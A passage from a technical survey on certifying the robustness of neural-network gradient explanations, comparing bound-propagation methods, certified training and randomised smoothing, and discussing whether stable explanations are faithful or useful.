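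*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended linear bounds to the backward pass to limit how fast a network's output can change within a box. For a class score, the maximum rate of change is the largest possible sum of absolute gradient entries in that box. The calculation also produces lower and upper limits for each entry, which together form a gradient box.

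The backward pass multiplies the gradient J arriving at an unstable neuron by the neuron's derivative s, which lies in [0, 1]. If J can be negative or positive, with limits L and U, the product lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). These bounds have a crease at zero, so Shi and colleagues replace them with straight lines:

L(U − J)/(U − L) ≤ J·s ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

The paper proves that no other linear bounds are tighter. RecurJac, an earlier algorithm for the same task, uses the constants L and U in this case. The gap between the two lines is on average half the gap between the constants.

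The larger benefit comes when J reaches several neurons. Suppose J lies in [−1, 1], an unstable neuron contributes J·s to a feature's gradient, and a stable one contributes −J. Adding the two intervals gives [−2, 2]. The upper line gives J·s ≤ (J + 1)/2, so J·s − J ≤ (1 − J)/2, which is at most 1. The lower line similarly gives a lower bound of −1. The resulting range, [−1, 1], is exact.

This relaxation doesn't help with the first cancelling pair, where J is known exactly and only s is uncertain. The method still lets the two copies switch independently, so δ remains (2, 2).

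The table gives bounds on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, averaged over 100 test images. The times are for Shi and colleagues' method. The simplest method multiplies the norms of all the layers. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data | Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 fully connected layers | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 |
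| MNIST | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 1,707,253 | 79,275 | 18,638 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 365,293,440 | 12,502,332 | 1,049,448 | 30 |
| TinyImageNet | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 1,512,185 | 24,032 | 4,557 | 95 |
| TinyImageNet | 4 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 87,148,664 | 714,189 | 25,096 | 137 |

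The improvement over RecurJac ranges from a factor of 1.6 on the smallest network to 28 on the last one. A bound of about a million on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network is very unlikely to certify an explanation. Nobody can compute the exact value for a network of this size, so it is unclear how far the bound exceeds it. Linear relaxation is not always tighter than RecurJac: for a two-layer network on synthetic data, it gave 16.00 and RecurJac gave 15.45.

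Branch and bound can tighten the bound with more computation. It picks an unstable neuron, computes one bound with the neuron on and another with it off, and keeps the larger. It then splits other neurons the same way until time runs out. About 50 seconds of this lowered the bound from 688 to 397 on the fully connected MNIST network, but a minute lowered it only from 5,473 to 5,459 on the convolutional one.

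One of their experiments comes close to certifying an explanation. On the Adult dataset, they let one feature take any value in its observed range, held the others fixed and checked whether the gradient for that feature stayed positive. They proved that the predicted score for a high income rises with weekly working hours for 98 of 100 people, with education for 58 and with age for 40. With RecurJac, the counts were 95, 55 and 32. Such a proof guarantees the sign of a feature's attribution over a wide range of that feature's values, but only if the person's other features stay the same.

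Shi and colleagues applied the method only to networks that were already trained. At 5 seconds per image, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take more than three days if the computer processed them one by one.

### Linear bounds forward, intervals backward

In their work on corrupted training data, Sosnin and colleagues bound gradients with respect to the weights. They use a combination that takes less computation, applying linear bounds to the forward pass and intervals to the backward pass. They found that linear bounds on both passes gave looser results because they differentiate the loss, which involves softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. Linear bounds on softmax can be orders of magnitude wider than the obvious limits of 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by differentiating the class scores instead.

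When the weights also have intervals, linear bounds are not always tighter than ordinary interval bounds, even on the forward pass, because the order in which one multiplies interval matrices affects the width of the result. Linear bounds tended to be tighter in deeper networks, and interval bounds were sometimes tighter in shallow, wide ones. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute both and keep the tighter limit for each number.

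For a network with m layers of n neurons, the work of computing linear bounds grows as m²n³, compared with mn² for interval bounds. The ratio between them is mn, or about 1,000 for four layers of 256 neurons, although parallel hardware can narrow the gap. Their largest experiment used a steering network for self-driving cars, with convolutional layers of up to 64 filters. They retrained only the fully connected layers, so they didn't have to bound the gradients of the convolutional ones.

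### Exact solving

Mixed-integer programming can find the exact limits. It gives each unstable neuron an on/off variable and adds constraints that tie this variable to the neuron's pre-activation. Both copies in the cancelling pair would have to switch together, so the solver would return a width of zero.

Exact solvers can be slow because the number of on/off patterns grows exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. Twenty unstable neurons have over a million patterns. A solver can rule out many of them at once, but its worst-case running time is still exponential. Shi and colleagues ran an exact solver called LipMIP on a network with 16 inputs and three layers, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, and stopped it after 1,000 seconds. The table compares the bounds as the ball grows.

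| ε | Exact value | Solver time | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | With branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 8 s | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 404 s | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | unknown | over 1,000 s | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | unknown | over 1,000 s | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

In the smallest ball, every method gave the exact value to two decimal places, probably because few neurons could switch. In the largest ball, linear relaxation gave a bound of 40.34, which is looser than the 33.02 obtained by multiplying the layer norms and ignoring the ball. The radius therefore affects looseness as much as the choice of method does.

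An exact gradient box would also require two separate searches per feature, one for each limit, or 1,568 for an MNIST image.

### Why a tighter bound need not train better

A bound used in training has to be easy to minimise as well as tight. Bounds from linear relaxation can be hard to minimise because their lines can change abruptly. For an unstable ReLU whose input a lies between l and u, a common rule chooses the lower line a if u is larger than −l, and the flat line 0 otherwise. If l is −0.1 and u drops from just above 0.1 to just below it, the lower bound at a = −0.1 jumps from −0.1 to 0. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient does not account for this. Mao and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis that attributes the poor training results of tighter relaxations to harder optimisation problems of this kind.

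Another advantage of intervals is that training on them reduces their slack. An exact penalty on the cancelling pair is zero, so training would leave the pair in place, and a later check with intervals would still give δ = (2, 2). The interval penalty is 4, so training with it shrinks both neurons until they vanish, which doesn't reduce accuracy because the pair does nothing. Experiments by Mao and colleagues support this account for predictions, since interval training raised tightness almost to 1 and methods without intervals barely raised it.

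The same pressure also removes useful cancellations. In a two-layer network without activation functions, with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, exact intervals allow at most 2d − 1 of the d² entries in the product of the weight matrices to have freely chosen signs. With d = 10, this is 19 out of 100. Mao and colleagues see this restriction as an explanation for the accuracy lost in interval training.

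*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compared training methods for certified predictions using the same convolutional architecture, the same final verifier and carefully tuned settings. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output. MTL-IBP combines intervals with an attack. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Data and radius | Ordinary training, accuracy | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | MTL-IBP |
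|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.94 / 98.21 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The slightly tighter CROWN-IBP achieved higher certified accuracy than plain intervals in three of the five settings. Looser bounds therefore do not always train better, although plain intervals gave almost 3 points higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the larger radius.

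### Mixing attacks with bounds

MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of two losses:

(1 − κ)·L_attack + κ·L_interval.

The training loss is an average of the loss on the worst input that an attack finds and an interval upper bound on the loss. The true worst-case loss lies between the two and may be higher than their average, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss, and a separate verifier has to certify the finished network. SABR, a related method, uses an attack to find a high-loss input and then propagates intervals from a small box around it instead of from the whole ball of allowed inputs.

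On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, MTL-IBP gained 11 points of accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy over plain intervals. At the larger radius, certified accuracy hardly changed, but ordinary accuracy rose by almost 6 points. The interval term is still needed. A network trained only on attacks at the smaller radius was 88.67% accurate and correctly classified 72.41% of images under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

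Some of the apparent progress reflects better tuning. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* tried 300 configurations of each method for each dataset and radius. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of ordinary accuracy over its best earlier results. Plain intervals, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all gave some of the best trade-offs at 8/255, with modest differences between them. The paper also found that choosing settings on the test images, which is common in this field, inflates the results. Tuning on separate images gave worse trade-offs in every comparison, so the figures in the table above are probably somewhat optimistic.

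*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* changes the attack term. It first trains a teacher network on attacked images, then trains a student to give each attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered image. An interval term keeps the student certifiable. This raised certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over a method that matches the teacher's internal features instead.

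These results all concern predictions. The corresponding loss for explanations would combine the search-based G-NORM penalty with the widths used by Grad. Cert.:

L(f(x), y) + α[(1 − κ)·(largest change found by a search) + κ·Σᵢ δᵢ].

The gradient box would still provide the certificates after training. Wicker and colleagues compare the two penalties as separate methods, and Ghitu and colleagues also use either a search or a bound. A mixture might recover some of the 20 points lost on BloodMNIST, because gradient intervals accumulate slack in both the forward and backward passes, which leaves the penalty more to remove. But the search term would bring back the second derivatives and the softplus substitute that Grad. Cert. avoids, and it would take an experiment to tell whether the trade is worthwhile.

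### Pooling, batch normalisation and deeper classifiers

The interval method of Wicker and colleagues doesn't cover pooling or batch normalisation. This excludes VGG-16, the classifier that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked, because it contains five max-pooling layers. It also excludes standard ResNets, which use batch normalisation throughout.

Batch normalisation is the easier of the two to add. In a trained network it multiplies each value by one fixed number and adds another, so it is affine and the backward pass only multiplies by the first number. During training, the scaling depends on the mean and variance of the current batch. Certified training of predictions usually calculates these from the unperturbed images and reuses them for the intervals. Mao and colleagues treat batch normalisation as a standard part of their benchmark because earlier work found that placing it before every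 ReLU improves interval training.

Average pooling is also affine. Max pooling passes the gradient only to the largest value in each window, so one could assign a derivative in [0, 1] to every value that might be the largest, as for an unstable neuron. The resulting bounds are sound but loose. If any of four values could be the largest, the intervals include cases where the gradient reaches all four or none, although in the network it reaches exactly one.

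Supporting these layers would not make a deep classifier certifiable, because the bounds would still get looser over its many layers. Shi and colleagues say their tighter method still has difficulty with ResNets with tens of convolutional layers. Ghitu and colleagues reported no certified results even for ResNet-18.

### Guarantees for transformers

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for larger models, including the language model GPT-2, but it bounds attention weights rather than gradients or feature attributions. An attention weight measures how much one position in a text draws on another within one part of a transformer, called a head, not how much the model's output depends on a word.

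Their main test checks whether the position with the highest attention weight stays the same throughout a perturbation ball. Two others limit the total weight on chosen positions and how widely a head spreads its attention.

The method is more precise than interval bounds because it keeps track of how quantities depend on each other. For example, the attention weights for a position must add up to 1. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Going by the intervals alone, the first two could both be 0.5, so we can't prove that the first is larger. But the three lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Zhang and colleagues also describe the inputs to attention with polynomials in shared variables, which preserves the relationship between quantities that the model multiplies together.

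The table gives the share of cases in which each method certified the top position in the second layer. The attack column gives the share in which sampling and gradient search found no change.

| Model | ε | Intervals | Zhang and colleagues' method | Attack | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 0.002 | 3.8% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-2 small (124 million weights) | 0.001 | 26.9% | 47.9% | 78.1% | about 22 s |
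| GPT-2 medium (355 million weights) | 0.0005 | 10.7% | 41.1% | 90.9% | about 45 min |

The perturbations apply to the word vectors. A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the results don't cover replacing even one word.

The results beyond the first layer are also weaker than proofs. Zhang and colleagues approximate the earlier layers by their derivatives at the original input and add a margin for the error. They estimate this margin from samples, which can miss the worst point in the ball, and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They describe all their certificates as sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials.

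They also derive a proven margin, but on a small four-layer transformer it was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate. The error in the approximation depends on how much the derivatives change between the original input and the other points in the ball. A tight, proven margin for GPT-2 would therefore require a tight bound on that change, which the gradient box provides for small networks.

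## What a gradient certificate says about other explanations and their quality

The gradient box contains the gradient at every input in the perturbation ball, but software often displays an attribution calculated from gradients, such as SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. The same box can be used to bound some of these attributions, while others need bounds at inputs outside the ball. A proven limit on how far a heatmap can change does not show that the heatmap describes the model correctly or helps anyone.

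### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient entry by the value of its feature. Both numbers lie in known intervals, so multiplying the intervals gives limits on the score. In the two-neuron ReLU example at x = (1, 0.9) with ε = 0.1, the gradient box is [1, 2] × [0, 1] and the features range over [0.9, 1.1] and [0.8, 1.0], so the scores lie in [0.9, 2.2] and [0, 1.0]. These limits are exact because each one is the score at some input in the ball.

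These scores can change even when the gradient is constant. At ε = 0.04, the gradient box is the single point (2, 0), but the first score still ranges from 1.92 to 2.08 because x₁ changes. The width of this range is 2ε times the size of the gradient entry. Grad. Cert. does not directly reduce this width, because it penalizes changes in the gradient, not the gradient's size.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input. If no noise value is larger than r, every noisy copy of every input in the ball lies within ε + r of x. The average of several points in a box is also in the box, so the gradient box for radius ε + r contains every possible SmoothGrad explanation.

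This larger box can be much wider. For example, with ε = 0.04 and r = 0.06, the combined radius is 0.1 and the box grows from a single point to [1, 2] × [0, 1]. Some of that growth reflects actual variation in SmoothGrad. If the noise is uniform, SmoothGrad ranges from (2, 0) to about (1.65, 0.35) over the ball, while the plain gradient stays constant. Smoothing makes this explanation less stable because the noise reaches a crease outside the ball.

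SmoothGrad normally uses Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so one would have to clip it. The usual noise levels are also high. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, used a standard deviation of 15% of the pixel range when they compared networks. Uniform noise with that standard deviation reaches 26% of the range in each direction. Wicker and colleagues tested their medical networks at a radius of 2.5%. A box covering both that radius and the noise would be over eleven times as large, and interval bounds would probably be too loose to certify anything.

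### Integrated gradients depend on the whole path

For each feature i, integrated gradients multiplies xᵢ − aᵢ by the average gradient along the line from the reference input a to x. Most of that line lies outside the ball around x, so a gradient box around x cannot limit the average.

An explanation that averages the gradient along the path from a to x can change even when the gradient certificate is the best possible, with δ = 0. One example is f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at x = (1, 0.9), with ε = 0.1 and a = (0, 0). The neuron is on throughout the ball, so the gradient there is always (1, 1) and δ is zero. But the neuron is off at a and switches on 53% of the way to x, so the average gradient along the path is 0.47 for both features. It is 0.41 for the path to (0.9, 0.8) and 0.52 for the path to (1.1, 1.0).

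A sound calculation needs several boxes. One way is to cut the path into ten equal pieces and, for each piece, compute the gradient box over a region that contains that piece of every path from a to an input in the ball. In the example, the neuron is off in the first four pieces, unstable in the next two and on in the last four. The average gradient therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which contains the true range of 0.41 to 0.52. Multiplying the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 by the interval for xᵢ − aᵢ gives limits on the score.

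This takes ten times as much computation as a single box, and training on it would too. Software usually approximates the average with a fixed number of points along the path. Certification is then slightly easier, since it takes one box per point and a point halfway along the path needs only half the radius.

### Rankings and directions

People often look only at the k features whose scores have the largest absolute values. The interval for each score gives a lower and an upper bound on its absolute value, and the lower bound is 0 if the score could be positive or negative. The top k set is guaranteed not to change if the smallest lower bound among its features is above the largest upper bound among all the others.

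For images this condition is very strict. If 784 scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring scores would differ by only 0.0013, so even tiny intervals would overlap around the cut-off. Counting how many features must stay in the top k is more practical. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than k others could equal or exceed its lower limit. Suppose k = 2 and three features have the intervals [5, 6], [3, 4.5] and [2, 4]. The first feature is certain to stay in the top two, but either of the others could take second place. This count gives a guaranteed minimum for the top-pixel overlap that Ghorbani and colleagues measured under attack.

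Two features can keep the same ranking even when the intervals bounding their scores overlap. For example, if the scores are 1 + s and s, with s anywhere between 0 and 2, their intervals are [1, 3] and [0, 2], but the first score is always larger by 1. A tighter test bounds the difference between the two scores directly. The last step of the backward pass multiplies by the first layer's weights, and subtracting one feature's weights from the other's before this step lets the shared part of the scores cancel.

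Training could also target the ranking of features. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, 2023) defines "explanation thickness", a measure of how stable the ranking of the most important features is, and derives surrogate bounds that the training method R2ET uses to increase it. In experiments, R2ET kept accuracy while making explanations more robust to attacks, but it does not certify individual inputs. With the gradient box, a similar loss could penalise only the overlap between the gradient ranges of the top features and those of the rest. It would not penalise changes that preserve the ranking, so the network might lose less accuracy than with Grad. Cert.

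Wang and Kong convert a limit on distance into a limit on angle for cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two explanations. If an explanation g can move by at most a Euclidean distance T, and T is less than the length of g, then g can turn by at most the angle whose sine is T/‖g‖₂. This follows from geometry alone, so the angle limit is sound whenever T is. In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.1, the original gradient is (2, 0) and the farthest point in the box is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. The sine is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees, which is exactly how far an attacker can turn the explanation. Bounding the dot product and the lengths separately, as Wicker and colleagues propose, would give a looser limit of 63 degrees.

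### A bound that rests on an approximation

Wang and Kong's own values of T are not sound, because they rest on a linear approximation of the attribution at x. Their method is appealing because it applies to the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, needs no special training, and works on networks as large as ResNet-18.

Under an ℓ₂ limit, the bounds needed a correction to hold against every attack tested. For integrated gradients, up to 6.2% of the attacked explanations on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST exceeded the uncorrected bound, compared with at most 0.42% on CIFAR-10. The attack in this test was designed to change predictions, so one aimed at the explanations might have exceeded the bound more often.

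To correct the bound, Wang and Kong move the input a distance ε in the direction where the approximation predicts the largest change. They measure the actual change at that single point, and if it is larger than predicted, they multiply the bound by the ratio of the actual change to the predicted change. In the earlier example of a sharp softplus neuron, the approximation missed a steep fall in the slope to the left of x. A linear approximation predicts an equal change in both directions, so the software might check the right side instead. The change there is almost zero, so the bound would stay far too low.

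Under an ℓ∞ limit, Wang and Kong use a looser formula for the bound, and no explanation changed by more than this bound in a 200-step attack of the kind that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced. For an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the average change under attack was 0.41, compared with an average bound of 0.76. Their method is therefore useful for comparing the fragility of networks too large for interval bounds, but it cannot certify an explanation.

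Within the linear approximation, requiring the attacker to preserve the predicted label does not lower the ℓ₂ bound when there is one rival class. Moving the input in either of two opposite directions changes the explanation equally, and at least one of those directions does not help the rival class.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Randomised smoothing, the technique behind the pixel-level certificates from 2025, needs no bounds on the network's internal calculations. Take one pixel and ask whether it is among the top tenth of scores. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and record the share p of noisy copies for which the answer is yes. The noisy copies of two similar images come from largely overlapping distributions, so this share cannot differ much between them. If p is above one half, it provably stays above one half for every image within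 a Euclidean distance of

σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and p = 0.9, that distance is 0.15 × 1.28 = 0.19.

The argument uses only the outputs, so it works for many attribution methods and for large networks. Training does not have to change, but a network that was not trained on noisy images may give erratic outputs on them.

The guarantee covers the majority answer over the noisy copies, not the heatmap of the original image. It is also slightly uncertain, because one can only estimate p from a sample. If each of 784 pixels gets its own certificate at 99% confidence, about eight could be wrong, so a guarantee for the whole image requires much higher confidence for each pixel.

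Smoothing also limits changes in SmoothGrad. If the gradient of f is never longer than L, the exact Gaussian average of its gradients changes by at most Lε/σ within an ℓ₂ ball of radius ε. Ye and Farnia prove the matching result for noise on the weights. In the two-neuron network L is 2, so with σ = 0.15 and ε = 0.01 the SmoothGrad explanation changes by at most about 0.13, while the plain gradient jumps by 1.41 whenever the input crosses the second neuron's crease. But L is hard to bound tightly in a deep network, and in practice SmoothGrad averages the gradients of finitely many noisy copies, which adds sampling error.

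*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) gives a guarantee against an attacker with the opposite aim, who changes the prediction while keeping the explanation the same. For example, an attacker might swap a few words in a text to make a classifier mislabel it, while trying to keep those words' attribution scores low so that nobody notices them.

Their method explains an ensemble that classifies many random subsets of a text's words, with the other words masked, and takes a majority vote. A word's score is the fraction of the subsets containing it that are classified with the winning label, divided by the number of words in the text. Suppose a text has three words and each subset contains two. If {1, 2} and {1, 3} are classified as "positive" and {2, 3} as "negative", word 1 scores 1/3 and the other two score 1/6 each. The scores add up to 2/3, the share of subsets classified as "positive".

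An attacker who changes a few words can affect only the votes of subsets that contain them. The majority flips only if many of those subsets vote for the new label, which raises the scores of the changed words. Wang and Jia use this to guarantee that if an attacker flips the label by changing at most T words, at least a calculated number of the changed words will be among the e words with the highest scores. The guarantee holds with 99% confidence in their experiments, which use 10,000 random subsets per text. The guaranteed share of changed words rises when the explanation lists more words and falls when the attacker can change more words.

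The guarantee applies only to ensembles of this kind. For their certified text classifiers, Wang and Jia fine-tuned the language model BERT on masked text, because an ordinary classifier is not trained on text with most of the words missing.

| Method | What it limits | Certainty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient box | each entry of the input gradient | proof | optional, but intervals are usually too wide without it |
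| Wang and Kong | total change in a gradient-based attribution | approximation | no change |
| Randomised smoothing | majority answer for each pixel over noisy copies | chosen confidence, such as 99% | optional training on noisy images |
| Wang and Jia | how many altered features can escape the top e when the label flips | 99% confidence | fine-tuning on masked text |

### Should an explanation change when the output does?

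A gradient certificate does not protect against the attack that worries Wang and Jia, and can even guarantee that the attack works. In the earlier example where the correct class leads by 100x, the prediction can flip while the gradient of the lead stays the same, so the explanation cannot reveal the attack.

*Rethinking Robustness* objects more broadly that if a small change to the input alters the model's output, the explanation should be allowed to change too, because the model is behaving differently. In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per value changed the predicted class for about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%.

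The paper therefore calls two inputs similar only if they are close together and the score of the predicted class differs by at most a set amount. It measures robustness as the average distance between the explanation of an input and those of similar inputs. A generative network, trained separately for each image, produces the similar inputs. With this measure, the ranking of attribution methods was the same on well-trained and poorly trained networks, whereas with older measures it differed.

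This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula uses the plain Euclidean distance between explanations, so a method that produces small attribution scores will look robust on any network. The experiments also let the class score differ by up to 5 points, which can change the odds of that class by a factor of almost 150. The printed loss for the generative network is lowest when the class score drops by at least the set amount, although the aim is to keep the drop below that amount.

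The objection is sound for comparing attribution methods on a fixed model, but it is weaker against training with a bound. Training changes the model, and the explanation afterwards is still that model's true gradient. A stable explanation therefore means that the model's sensitivity to its inputs is stable too, not that a change in behaviour has been hidden.

A certificate for the whole ball also covers the narrower definition of similarity. The ball contains every similar input within a distance ε, so a limit on the largest change over the ball also limits the average change over those inputs.

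The objection applies to part of the Grad. Cert. penalty. The gradient of the loss varies with the network's confidence even where the class scores are linear. The penalty includes this variation, although it reflects a real difference in the output.

### Stability and faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if its scores reflect what the model uses. Researchers measure this in different ways, and the measures can disagree. Ye and Farnia use "fidelity" for closeness to the unsmoothed attribution, so the plain gradient has perfect fidelity by definition. *Rethinking Robustness* instead replaces random sets of features with a neutral value and checks whether the sets with higher total scores cause larger drops in the output.

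For small changes, a gradient box does limit how unfaithful the gradient can be. If f is the function whose gradient is the explanation, then for every x′ in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε,

|f(x′) − f(x) − g(x)·(x′ − x)| ≤ ε Σᵢ δᵢ.

The left side is the error in predicting the effect of the change from the scores. The inequality holds because the true effect is the average gradient between x and x′ multiplied by the change, and that average lies in the box. In the two-neuron example with ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Moving to (0.9, 1.0) lowers the output from 2.0 to 1.9, while the prediction from the gradient (2, 0) is 1.8, an error of 0.1. The sum on the right is the Grad. Cert. penalty, so lowering it makes the scores more accurate for small changes as well as more stable.

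Nothing similar holds for large changes. In the earlier example of an irrelevant patch that affects the output only between two levels of brightness, a certificate with a radius of 0.3 would guarantee that a black patch's score stays at zero within that radius. But turning the patch white raises the output by 2, so a user who concluded that the model ignores the patch would be wrong. Integrated gradients from a black reference would give a white patch the full 2 points, so they are more faithful here, even though they are harder to certify.

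Several studies report that making explanations more stable makes them less faithful. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that SmoothGrad has this trade-off and supported their theory with experiments on six explanation methods. The two-neuron network shows why one would expect it. As the noise grows, each neuron is on for about half of the noisy copies whatever the input, so SmoothGrad approaches (1, 0) for every input. That limit is perfectly stable but gives no information about the particular input.

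Ye and Farnia found a similar pattern for a different kind of stability, which is how little an explanation changes when someone retrains the network. They state that this stability does not imply resistance to attacks on the input. They trained two ResNet50 classifiers on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and compared the 500 most important pixels in the two heatmaps of each test image. The average overlap, measured as shared pixels divided by all the pixels in either set, was 0.061 for the plain gradient and 0.122 with smoothing. Adding more noise during smoothing also moved the heatmaps further from the unsmoothed ones.

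In *Rethinking Robustness*, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but the least faithful, while integrated gradients and gradient times input were less robust and more faithful. These results compare different methods on the same network, so they do not show that making a network smoother would make its gradient less faithful.

All three trade-offs arise from changing the explanation while the model stays the same, so they do not apply to Grad. Cert. or low-curvature training, which change the model and keep its true gradient as the explanation. Tan and Tian also prove a more relevant result, that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". For the input gradient, however, stable predictions do not guarantee a stable explanation, as the earlier example of an alternating class score showed. "For free"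 also describes only the explanation. Grad. Cert. lowers the model's accuracy, and a faithful explanation of a worse classifier may be less valuable than a rough explanation of a good one.

Little research has tested how faithful gradients are for larger input changes after bound-based training. The bias-detection study by Wicker and colleagues comes closest, but its results could reflect either a clearer explanation or greater reliance on the sensitive feature. One could test this directly by training the same network with and without the penalty, replacing sets of features with neutral values, and comparing how well the gradients predict the drops in output.

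A certificate covers one trained network, or a small range of weights around it, so it doesn't address the low overlap between retrained networks. Two networks with equally strong certificates could highlight different pixels in the same scan. Although this matters little to an engineer who only needs to debug one of them, it is a serious problem for a scientist who uses heatmaps to learn which part of the eye shows signs of anaemia, because a pattern that disappears after retraining is probably not a real sign of anaemia.

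### Are stable explanations more useful to people?

The distances used in most certificates are a poor guide to what people notice. In a heatmap of 784 pixels, raising one score from 0 to 1 gives the same mean squared error as shifting every score by 0.036. The first could add a bright spot that a doctor would investigate, and the second might be invisible. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues criticise norm-based distances for diverging from human perception, and measure the stability of the top k features instead. This is closer to how people read a heatmap, but it still treats replacing a top pixel with its neighbour the same as replacing it with one across the image.

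Wicker and colleagues report that Grad. Cert. made heatmaps sparser and that the highlighted pixels seemed to match the intuitively important parts of the image better. They showed the first test image of each medical dataset to avoid picking favourable examples. But a few images judged by eye are weak evidence, and a heatmap that matches human intuition is not necessarily faithful. For example, if a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's tag in the image, a faithful heatmap would highlight the tag.

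Ratings like those Bhusal and colleagues collected from students measure how convincing an explanation is. Testing whether a certified explanation is useful would require measuring people's decisions, for example whether doctors catch more of a classifier's mistakes when its heatmaps come with a certificate.
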